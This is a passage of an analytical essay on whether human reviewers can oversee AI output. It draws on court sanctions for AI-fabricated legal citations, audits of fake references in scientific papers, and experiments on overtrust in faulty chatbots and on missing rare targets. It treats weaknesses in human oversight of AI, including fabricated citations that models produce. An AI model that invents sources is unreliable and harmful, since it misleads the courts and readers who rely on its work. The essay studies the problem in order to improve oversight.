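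The firm then rechecked its other filings in the same matter and found more mistakes, including the wrong title for a United Nations report and the wrong subtitle for an Amnesty International report. It did not attribute these mistakes to AI, but its ordinary review had still missed them. That makes the review look weak, but people may have either skipped parts of it or checked the citations without noticing the errors.

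### A wrong title behind a working link

A copyright suit against Anthropic is a better-documented candidate for failed review. Music publishers wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's responses, and the parties disagreed about how large a sample Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, proposed a 25% margin of error in a sworn declaration. A footnote cited an article from *The American Statistician* in support, but the title and authors it gave did not match any real article.

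In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explained how this had happened. A colleague had found a real article through a Google search, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The team then checked the citation by hand. They clicked on the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they did not notice that the footnote gave a different title and authors. They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting step, one of which turned "Windward Environmental LLC" into "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

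If this account is accurate, review took place and failed. The error was harder to notice than a wholly invented case, since the link worked and led to a relevant article. Still, a reviewer could have caught it by comparing two titles, which takes no expertise.

The team had done the more demanding check but missed the easier error. This is an exception to the rule that a missed fake citation proves nobody read the source. The rule depends on a checker having to find the source from its citation, but a working link lets a checker reach the article and read it closely without using the title.

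The publishers disputed whether the team had got the harder question right. The real article suggests margins between 10% and 50%, which Dukanovic called entirely consistent with Chen's 25%. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers pointed out that Anthropic had told the court that a 25% margin was "widely accepted". Their argument is stronger, because an article that allows anything from 10% to 50% makes 25% a defensible choice but does not show that statisticians have accepted 25% in particular. Looking up the citation could not have settled this, because the reviewer also had to know what the article recommended and how strongly Anthropic had put its claim.

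Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen had doubts about the manual check. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) quotes her as finding it unclear how the error "could have escaped correction". According to a longer extract on Libertarian Guide, the "complete change in article title" troubled her most. She also noted that nobody had certified, as the district judge's rules required, that the lead lawyer had personally verified the content. She struck the paragraph containing the footnote. On the underlying dispute, she ordered a sample of five million records, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). Anthropic had wanted one million and the publishers 25 million.

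Her doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who opens an article to see whether it supports a sentence may barely glance at the title. The corrected volume and page numbers suggest that somebody compared the footnote with the source, but they also make it stranger that the same person missed the line above.

### Why lawyers' own accounts are weak evidence

The most explicit claim of a full check came in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. Tricia Lindsay had filed two briefs that cited many non-existent cases, and the court ordered her to describe in detail how she had written them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reports that she swore her typical process included checking case names, docket numbers and citations by hand against legal databases. If that were true of these briefs, her review failed, because she looked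 up one fake after another and recognised none of them. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called the claim "obviously false", because a manual check would have exposed each citation instantly, and fined her $2,500.

His reasoning can be put in numbers. Write *c* for the checking rate and *d* for the detection rate, as before. Among the errors that survive, the share that someone had actually checked is

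*c*(1 − *d*) / [*c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)]

Suppose lawyers check half of their citations, and a check exposes 99% of fakes. Out of every 1,000 fakes, 500 get through unchecked and 5 get through despite a check, so a lawyer who claims to have checked a fake that got through is telling the truth about 1% of the time. Now suppose they still check half of their citations, but someone who opens a linked article notices a wrong title only 70% of the time. Out of every 1,000 wrong titles, 500 get through unchecked and 150 get through despite a check, so the same claim is true about 23% of the time. These invented figures show why a judge should be readier to believe Latham & Watkins than Lindsay, who also had about a dozen bad citations to explain.

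Gorenstein's reasoning is sound for invented cases, but a judge who follows it will reject almost every claim that someone checked a fake case without noticing it was fake. Court records will therefore contain very few accepted examples of failed review for the easiest errors, even if a few real ones occur. This scarcity mostly reflects how easy the errors are to recognise, so it isn't independent proof that lawyers would have recognised them.

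Other lawyers' accounts also proved unreliable when courts examined them. For a later brief in *Flycatcher*, Feldman said he had listed every citation in a spreadsheet and downloaded every case, but the brief still cited a case that did not exist, and Failla did not believe him. In *Jordan*, Mason's account mentioned "one case," but there turned out to be more than a dozen citation errors. The court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* found that Renfer had not been candid.

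A lawyer who admits to skipping the check is more believable, since they are confessing to a breach of duty. But the admission can also be self-serving, since carelessness is less damaging to admit than dishonesty, as in *Mata*. Judges also tend to be more lenient with people who confess early. Edwards commended Wilkins for his honesty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and Wilkins's fine was less than half of Lindsay's.

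Even with these doubts, the cases fit the objection reasonably well. In *Flycatcher*, *Brooks* and *Jordan*, nobody seems to have made the comparison that would have exposed the errors. Only the Latham & Watkins team gave a detailed account of a relevant check that missed its error, and the judge was sceptical of that account. We can't tell from a handful of prominent cases precisely how often review fails and how often it never takes place.

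### Whether skipped review is a failure of oversight

Someone worried about oversight can accept all of this and reply that it makes no difference. A guard with good eyesight who sleeps through every shift still leaves the warehouse unguarded. Likewise, an oversight arrangement fails at its only purpose if nobody does the checks.

This is right as a claim about results, so the pessimist doesn't need to assume that people who miss easy errors can't see hard ones. If future overseers skip their checks as these lawyers did, they will miss both subtle and obvious errors.

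The reply is stronger because most of these lawyers had formal safeguards. They had a professional duty to read what they cited, and those in the two large firms also had written policies, training and colleagues to review their work. The citations still went unchecked. A company that plans to supervise an AI system through policies, training and approvals therefore has good reason to worry. Someone outside the drafting team eventually found the errors in each case, but each firm's own review had missed them.

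The reply uses "failed" to describe the whole review arrangement, so it doesn't address the detection rate. The pessimist's conclusion about harder errors requires that reviewers failed even when they looked. A burglary while the guard was asleep isn't evidence that he can't recognise a burglar. The Sullivan & Cromwell filing would support the Futurium essay's conclusion only if the firm's reviewers had carefully compared the citations with their sources, and the firm's letter does not establish that they did.

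The difference affects which remedy would work. A court could require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite, roughly as the judge in *Mata* ordered afterwards, or it could run every citation through a lookup service. Either would push the checking rate for invented cases towards 100%, and the catch rate would rise with it because those errors are so easy to recognise. Making people check for subtle errors helps only as far as they can recognise them. At the hypothetical detection rate of 40% used earlier, compulsory checking would still let 60% of subtle errors through, and at 5% it would let 95% through. None of these court cases shows how often people who check for subtle errors find them.

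Compulsory checking is also harder to enforce for subtle errors. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before he filed anything again. If that person skips an invented case, the case will show that they didn't check it, as Lindsay's did. But if a reviewer approves a flawed statistical analysis without thinking about it, the error looks the same as one a diligent reviewer missed, so a supervisor who sees the signed form may be unable to tell whether the reviewer did the work.

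## Whether the known cases are typical

The public knows about *Flycatcher*, *Brooks* and *Jordan* because someone noticed an error and a judge then wrote about it. The first objection is that the people in Charlotin's database are unusually careless. The records may also be unrepresentative because people notice some errors much more readily than others.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn looked at who the lawyers were. She took the US decisions in the database up to 7 October 2025, left out people representing themselves, and read the court orders in the remaining 114 cases. These cases involved 129 firms and government offices, since some involved more than one firm. Of the 129, 65 (50.4%) were lawyers practising alone, 51 (39.5%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only seven had more than 100 lawyers. The plaintiff's side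 was responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35.

The 90% figure alone is not strong support for the objection, because most law firms are small. Above the Law (2015), using American Bar Association data, reported that 95% of US law firms had 20 lawyers or fewer. Small firms therefore appear in Pfefferkorn's sample about as often as they would if every firm had the same chance of being included. But a firm of 500 lawyers files far more briefs than a firm of two, so a fairer comparison is with the number of lawyers in firms of each size.

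In 1995, 46.9% of American lawyers in private practice worked alone, according to American Bar Foundation figures in *Percentage of Solo Lawyers in Private Practice*. That figure is old but close to the 50.4% in Pfefferkorn's sample. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21% of the state's active lawyers practised alone and 37% worked in law firms. Of those in firms, 31% were at firms with more than 100 lawyers, so about 20% of the state's private practitioners worked in large firms. In Pfefferkorn's sample, large firms account for 7 of the 127 private practices, or 5.5%. If California resembles the rest of the country, a lawyer in a large firm was about a quarter as likely to appear in the sample as any other private practitioner.

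That difference is real, but carelessness is only one possible explanation. Many lawyers in large firms draft contracts and never file a brief. Those who do usually have paid databases and junior colleagues to help them check citations. Pfefferkorn stresses workload, and writes that AI tools must seem like a godsend to overworked lawyers in small offices. But large firms often face opponents with enough staff to look up every citation, so a large firm's fake citations may be more likely to be caught, and the true gap may be wider than the recorded one.

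Her figures are also getting old. Vaquill AI counted 361 US decisions involving lawyers for 2026, about three times her whole sample, and nobody seems to have repeated her breakdown by firm size on the newer cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, describes the lawyer cases as occurring across firm sizes and points to Sullivan & Cromwell. That example shows that the problem isn't confined to small practices, but not how often it happens in large ones.

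### Careless people or a careless process

In a post on the Open Legal Blog Archive, a former clerk to a federal judge argues that AI has only exposed lawyers who were already failing to do their job. Long before ChatGPT, the clerk would read the cases lawyers cited and find real opinions that had nothing to do with the argument. Large firms rarely cited such cases, and lawyers with less support did so more often. A 2025 commentary in Fortune makes the related claim that the known cases are outliers and that the vast majority of lawyers who use AI check its citations.

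Court records can't confirm the claim about the majority, because they don't show when a lawyer finds and deletes a fake citation. They support the weaker claim that some lawyers are much more prone to these errors than others. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them, a family-court lawyer, appeared in four within 30 days. The United States had 1.37 million lawyers in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025). If 129 incidents were distributed among them at random, there would be less than a 1% chance of any lawyer appearing more than once. Even if only 100,000 of them ever filed briefs, the chance would be about 8%.

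The risk clearly varies from person to person, but these repeats probably exaggerate how much. A judge or opponent who has caught a lawyer once will look harder at that lawyer's other filings. Someone who files several bad briefs in a month may also have written them all before learning about the problem with the first.

Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, used to defend AI and blame the lawyers. In *Has AI Managed To Make Lawyers Even Dumber?*, he asks whether AI is just exposing lawyers who were already too careless or is making lawyers careless by changing how they write briefs. Lawyers used to think an argument through partly by writing it. When the text arrives all at once, he suggests, checking citations starts to feel like an obstacle, so lawyers do it half-heartedly or hand it to another bot. He contrasts a supervisor who works on a brief with junior colleagues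 every day with one who assigns it, goes on holiday for three weeks, and first edits the draft six hours before the deadline.

The answer affects what to expect from future overseers. If the former clerk is right, an organisation could avoid the problem by hiring diligent people, whereas Patrice's view implies that even diligent people will become less careful as they hand over more of the work. Both could be partly true, and the growing number of cases fits either view, because more careless lawyers may be adopting AI or careful lawyers may be getting worse. A researcher could investigate this by comparing the same lawyers' briefs from before and after they started using AI, counting both invented cases and real ones that do not support the argument.

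### Who notices a fake

A bad citation usually enters the records only if someone notices it after filing. In Pfefferkorn's cases, the opposing lawyers, the court, or both noticed it. *Who Checks the Citations?* cites a series of rulings on how checking citations has shifted from the people who file documents to opponents, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it.

Opponents now also have a financial reason to look for fakes. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers have realised they can ask for compensation for time spent contesting a motion with fake citations. As more of them check, courts will record more cases even if the number of fakes stays the same.

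But opponents also miss fakes. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found invented quotations throughout one side's opening brief. The opposing lawyers had reportedly answered the brief without noticing them. The court fined the lawyer who filed it but did not make him pay his opponents' legal fees, partly because their lawyers had not reported the problem. If the court had also missed the fakes, *Noland* would not be among the known cases.

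In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, both judges said that someone on their staff had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. The known cases are therefore not limited to overworked lawyers practising alone. But the losing side in each case had good reason to read the order closely. An error in a routine order that nobody wanted to challenge could easily go unnoticed.

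The kind of error also affects whether it ends up in a written order. When the former clerk found that a cited case was real but didn't support the argument, the clerk discounted the rest of the brief, and the court might take no further action. An invented case is harder to explain away, so it is more likely to lead to a hearing and a written order.

Suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 real cases that do not support their arguments. If court opinions mention 300 of the invented cases and 30 of the unsupportive ones, a reader of the records would conclude that invented cases are ten times as common. Real court records probably overstate the share of invented cases in the same way, so the errors in them are likely to be easier to spot than the errors lawyers actually file. The records omit many errors that no opponent, clerk or judge recognised, and those are the most relevant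 to the worry about subtle errors.

### Why a case count gives no miss rate

The rate at which lawyers miss fake citations is the number they missed divided by the number AI tools gave them. Court records include only some of the missed fakes and don't show how many fakes lawyers received in total. Clio compares the caught cases with roughly 200 million court filings, which makes the problem look tiny, but concedes that some fakes go uncaught and that the 200 million include all the filings people wrote without AI.

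Write *R* for the number of recorded cases, *s* for the share of missed fakes that courts end up recording, and *N* for the number of AI drafts that contained a fake. Treating each recorded case as one draft,

miss rate = *R* / (*s* × *N*)

For US lawyers in 2026 up to October, *R* is 361. Nobody knows *N*, but an experiment in *Who Checks the Citations?* gives a sense of its possible size. Eight generations of ChatGPT models wrote legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and the researchers counted a citation as fake if it matched no real case or belonged to a case with a different name. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

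If 1.23% of citations are fake, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. At 6.57%, the chance is about 74%. These figures assume that fakes occur independently, though they probably cluster. If 1% of American lawyers, or 13,700 people, each had a model like these draft one such brief in 2026, between about 3,000 and 10,000 of the drafts would contain a fake. If 10% of lawyers did it, the number could reach 100,000. The table shows what share of these drafts lawyers would have filed with a fake still in them, based on the 361 recorded cases.

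| Share of missed fakes that courts record | 3,000 drafts with a fake | 10,000 drafts with a fake | 100,000 drafts with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 24% | 7% | 0.7% |
| One fifth | 60% | 18% | 1.8% |

The same number of cases could arise whether lawyers miss most of the fakes or hardly any. Anyone who cites the hundreds of cases as a sign of widespread failure, or dismisses them as outliers, is therefore relying on a guess about *N*. A growing count doesn't show who is right either, because *N* grows as more lawyers use AI and *s* grows as more opponents look for fakes.

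### An experiment with law students

A better sample would consist of people not chosen for their mistakes. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with upper-level law students (137 of them, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*). The students did six realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. o1-preview is a general model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI is a legal research tool that retrieves real sources first.

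Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, but students left more hallucinations in it with o1-preview than with Vincent. *Ready for Primetime*, by Vincent's maker vLex, reports that the study counted 11 with o1-preview, which the researchers called substantially higher. An earlier version of the paper, summarised by the research organisation GovAI under the same title, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reports that students left roughly as many hallucinations with Vincent as with no AI. vLex and OpenAI provided their tools free of charge but did not fund the trial.

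The trial bears on Patrice's question because the same students worked with and without AI. They were randomly assigned which tasks to do with o1-preview, so the extra errors in that work can't be due to careless people choosing the tool. That counts against the view that the lawyers in the database would have made just as many errors without AI. But it doesn't show that AI made the students less careful. A student who writes without AI has few invented sources to remove, so the same amount of checking will miss more of them when a tool adds them.

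If every student finished both o1-preview tasks, they handed in 274 pieces of work containing 11 hallucinations, or about one for every 25. A miss rate would also have to count the hallucinations that students removed. The students caught none if o1-preview gave them only those 11, but 90% if it gave them 110. The researchers would need the model's raw answers to calculate the rate. The students also had no client, no opponent and no risk of a fine, so practising lawyers might check more than they did, although lawyers also have other cases competing for their time.

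### Audits of published references

In science, researchers can check the references in every paper at a conference, whether or not anyone has complained. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues checked the conference's papers for the detection company GPTZero. They scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 51 of them, or about 1%. A heading on GPTZero's page gives 53 papers, as did Fortune. At least three referees had reviewed each paper.

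Some of these fakes were crude enough to spot without a database. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Several ended in an identification number with "XXXX" in place of the last digits. Anyone who read the reference list should have noticed these, so the authors and referees almost certainly hadn't read it. One paper contained 13 of the fakes. Other entries in GPTZero's list look more like ordinary mistakes, including a citation that left out two of a real paper's authors and added a wrong one.

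The 1% is probably a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and then searches the web for those it can't match. They counted only references that cite nonexistent works or list substantially wrong authors. At NeurIPS and a leading security conference in 2025, roughly one paper in twenty contained at least two likely fakes. That is about five times GPTZero's rate, even though a paper needed two fakes to count. GPTZero's rate is probably lower because it listed only the cases it had confirmed, out of what it said were hundreds. Russinovich and colleagues also found likely fakes in award-winning papers.

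Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three series of language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 740,000 references, kept those that mentioned a language-processing conference or arXiv, and flagged any whose title had no close match in the databases. The researchers checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand and found at least one fabricated reference in 295 of them. The other nine-tenths were false alarms, mostly because the software had misread a reference or matched titles too crudely. The true number of papers with fabricated references is probably higher than 295, because the scan skipped so many references.

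*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four venues' proceedings from 2021 and 2025. Every 2025 volume contained at least one reference that the researchers could show to be false, and at some venues such references appeared in up to 6% of papers.

The largest audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), used software to scan almost 2.5 million medical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. It checked only the 77% of references that had an identification number from PubMed, the main index of medical research, so it would have missed an invented article without one. Three people reviewed a sample of the software's results and confirmed 91% of them, but this review could not measure how many fakes the software had missed.

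| Audit | Papers | Share with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% with at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5% with at least two |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference | 3.7% with at least one |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four venues in 2025 | up to 6% with at least one |
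| Topaz and colleagues | Medical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% with at least one |

These audits don't rely on complaints, and they still find fake references in work by successful researchers. At EMNLP, the share of affected papers rose from 0.4% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. Researchers' temperaments can't have changed that much in a year, so new tools and new ways of using them are the most likely explanation for most of the rise. Smaller fields show the same pattern. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

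In every audit, researchers found no fake references in most papers, as we would expect if the objection were right. But many authors probably never asked a model for a reference. If a fifth of the EMNLP authors had, and all the fakes came from them, then the 3.7% of all papers with fakes would be 18.5% of the papers by those authors. People who miss fakes would then be hard to dismiss as a few careless outliers. If nearly everyone had used a model, then most users probably either checked the references or got lucky.

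A fake reference also doesn't prove that the paper's author used AI. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager that has already picked it up. An author who does this still hasn't opened the source, but copying a reference from an apparently reliable index is more forgivable than trusting a chatbot.

None of these audits measures what share of fake citations referees catch, because all of them start from published papers. Measuring that would require scanning submissions before review and checking afterwards which fakes got through. Referees probably do badly, given that they missed references to "Firstname Lastname", but published papers alone can't show how badly.

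Readers don't seem to make up for this after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, and that most people "assume someone is checking". Some journals may be slow to act, since the audit came out only in May 2026. Still, any reader could have caught the fake citations by looking them up, and some had been published for years.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable audit on a random sample of court filings. The closest thing is a study of 1,600 federal filings by people representing themselves, which estimated that AI-generated text had risen from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes the study for relying on AI-detection software, which it describes as a suspect method. Even if those estimates are right, they measure AI use rather than the filing of false citations.

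An audit of citations would be laborious but feasible. Software could look up every case in the sampled briefs, and a person with access to a paid database would have to check the ones it couldn't find. The manual check is essential because a failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake. *Who Checks the Citations?* included 132 genuine citations in its test set that returned no result on CourtListener, and one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as fake. If the researchers also recorded the size of each firm, they could see whether large firms really file fewer fakes per brief. By comparing their results with the court records, they could estimate how many fakes opponents and judges never notice.

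## Whether higher stakes and more effort lead to more checking

The third objection is that missed citations are a poor guide to how people would oversee powerful AI systems, because those people might work in conditions that lead them to check far more than a hurried lawyer does. Steven Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, said he hadn't had time to visit the library where he could have looked up his cases. For people overseeing powerful AI, checking could be their whole job, and their employer could train them and pay for as many hours as they needed. They would also know that a missed error might do enormous damage.

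The objection is that people check more when they have more to lose, and when they have time, training and a clear duty to check. Both claims are mainly about the checking rate. Training might also help reviewers recognise errors, but motivation alone won't help them find what is wrong with an argument they don't understand.

### Bigger penalties

American courts have raised the stakes for lawyers since the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit ordered the two lawyers described earlier to pay their opponents' fees of $26,315.09 and fined each of them $45,000, for a total of $116,315.09, according to Mondaq. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts the fine at $15,000 each, perhaps because that was the amount for each of three appeals. With either fine, the total was more than ten times the *Mata* penalty.

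Some courts went beyond monetary penalties. UIC Law Library describes three decisions from the last two days of that month. A judge in Oregon permanently dismissed one side's claims, a judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising in that court for three months, and another Alabama judge recommended that the state bar find a lawyer incompetent to practise. A sanction can also keep a lawyer out of later cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Massachusetts judge who refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case because a federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned the lawyer the year before over eight invented cases.

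These threats don't stop everyone. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his precedents was made up and promised it wouldn't happen again. According to Scientific American, one justice noted that the lawyer then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". A court sanctioned at least one other lawyer that week for continuing after a warning.

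Such cases show that a warning can fail completely, but not how often, because courts have no reason to write about a lawyer who starts checking after a warning. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. That might be because most people learn from being caught, or because many of the cases were only a few months old when she counted them, which left the lawyers little time to reoffend.

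The total number of cases is also hard to interpret. Charlotin told Scientific American in spring 2026 that his database had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, after growth that had looked exponential the previous autumn. Suppose lawyers used AI for twice as many briefs while the number of recorded decisions stayed the same. Lawyers must have become better at removing fake citations if the tools still put them in the same share of briefs, but they may have been checking no better than before if that share had halved.

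The timing doesn't settle the question either. Several of the harshest decisions came at the end of March, so they could affect only later filings. Robert's quarterly figures fall after that, as we would expect if the penalties were working, but the better tools and recording delays mentioned earlier could also explain the fall.

The kind of error has changed too. Calvert quotes the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". The threat of punishment may have led lawyers to check that their cases exist, which is quick, but not to read them, which takes much longer. But newer models that invent fewer cases would produce the same change even if lawyers' habits had stayed the same.

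### Experiments with a faulty AI

Researchers can test the effect of incentives more directly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, access to one raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI system's answers with minimal scrutiny.

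In the third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. Another 212 people got no bonus and no feedback. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the first group rejected its answer 42.3% of the time and the second group 20.0%. Pay and feedback more than doubled the rejection rate, but the first group still accepted the wrong answer 57.7% of the time. Twenty cents is a very small stake, and the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because nobody got just one of them.

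Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot. People with pay and feedback got this question right 64.2% of the time, against 42.4% for the others. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, the two groups' accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7%, in both cases a little over 70% of their accuracy alone. Pay and feedback seem to have made people work harder at the puzzles in general, without reducing the proportion of accuracy they lost to bad advice. This comparison is rough because it relies on one question per person, but it suggests that people could have solved many of the puzzles they got wrong, and that they accepted the chatbot's answer instead of working out their own.

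In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 people only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer answers right, but when they consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). This is evidence against blaming deadlines, but it may not carry over to a lawyer with a brief due that night. A person can solve a short puzzle in a minute or two, but checking twenty citations takes much longer, so a deadline can leave no time for it.

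In the Boston University experiment described earlier, which also had a time limit, the warning significantly increased checking of source summaries but not of maths. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the students hadn't exactly ignored the message, but that it was "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". This suggests that warnings help most where people are already prepared to doubt the AI. Scientific American doesn't report how large the increase was, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a training course would achieve.

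The experiment with the gravest stakes simulated drone strikes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two runs of it, with 135 and 423 participants. The researchers first reminded everyone that mistakes could mean the deaths of children. Each participant then saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

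When the robot disagreed, people changed their answers 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Holbrook told Scientific American that "these people were really trying".

However, none of these participants could check anything. The symbol had gone, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right, so they could only decide whose judgement to trust. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Because there were only two possible answers, it was reasonable for people who believed the robot was more likely to be right to switch to its answer. Their mistake was to think so highly of the robot, which had told them it was fallible. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether high stakes make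 people carry out a check that is available to them. It's more relevant to an overseer who has no independent way to verify an AI system's answer.

The stakes did have some effect. People were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified the target as civilians, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill by mistake. By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, reports that participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and that none mentioned following it blindly. But they were judging moral dilemmas, and people may trust their own opinion on these more than their memory of a flashing image. They may also have followed the advice more than they admitted.

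### Why people may check less as errors become rarer

A check costs something every time, but it pays off only when there is an error to find. Write *p* for the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *d* for the detection rate, *L* for the loss that follows if the error stays in, and *k* for the cost of the check. The check is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to look up the 20 citations in a brief. If 1.23% of citations are fake, as for one of the models described earlier, the brief has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. Suppose also that someone notices a filed fake half the time and that the lawyer then loses $5,000, so *L* is $2,500. If the lawyer recognises 99% of fakes, the check prevents about $540 in losses on average, so it is worth its $300 cost.

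If a better model invents only one citation in 1,000, the chance of a fake in the brief drops to about 2%, and the same check saves about $50. A lawyer who cared only about money would stop checking. The penalty would have to rise from $5,000 to about $30,000 to make the check worthwhile again. In general, if errors become ten times rarer, the stakes have to become ten times higher to keep the incentive to check the same.

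Whether people check depends on how likely they think an error is. Schwartz said it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. Someone who puts the chance at zero has no reason to check, however large the penalty. That doesn't explain the Alabama lawyer, who knew from experience that the tool invented cases. The chance of error also varies within a document. Mondaq quotes the Sixth Circuit as saying that AI tools are more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the point. A busy lawyer could therefore get much of the benefit of checking by starting with the citations for their weakest arguments.

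For subtle errors, *d* is lower and *k* is higher. Suppose 2% of an AI system's analyses contain a serious mistake, and an expert check that costs $3,000 catches the mistake 40% of the time. The check is worth its cost only if the mistake would do more than $375,000 of damage. If it would do $10 million of damage, the check prevents $80,000 of damage on average, so the company should pay for it. The objection is therefore right that high enough stakes can justify expensive checks even when errors are rare.

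The reviewer's own experience may suggest the opposite. An expert with that detection rate who reviews 50 analyses has about a 67% chance of finding no errors. They would then believe they had spent $150,000 worth of time confirming that the system is fine. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who never check "don't ever get to the ground truth", so they have no reason to question the AI. A reviewer who checks but misses the errors would be in much the same position.

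People also search less well when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in this task rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. They also become more reluctant to call something a target when they do look at it. Rarity can therefore lower both the checking rate and the detection rate.

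Breast cancer screening provides the best test of whether professionals can overcome this. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

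These radiologists had the training, duty and motivation that the objection describes, yet they missed more cancers when they believed real patients depended on them than they did in a study. The two settings differed in other ways, but it's hard to see why knowing they were in a study would matter more to the radiologists than a patient's life. Baggage screeners are also trained and explicitly required to look, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for them as high as 95%.

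Finding a tumour in an image is a different task from finding a mistake in an argument, so the effect may not be the same size. It should matter least for fabricated citations, because someone who looks up an invented case can hardly overlook an empty result. Reading a long analysis for a mistake that may not be there is more like the radiologists' task.

### A company that doubled its output

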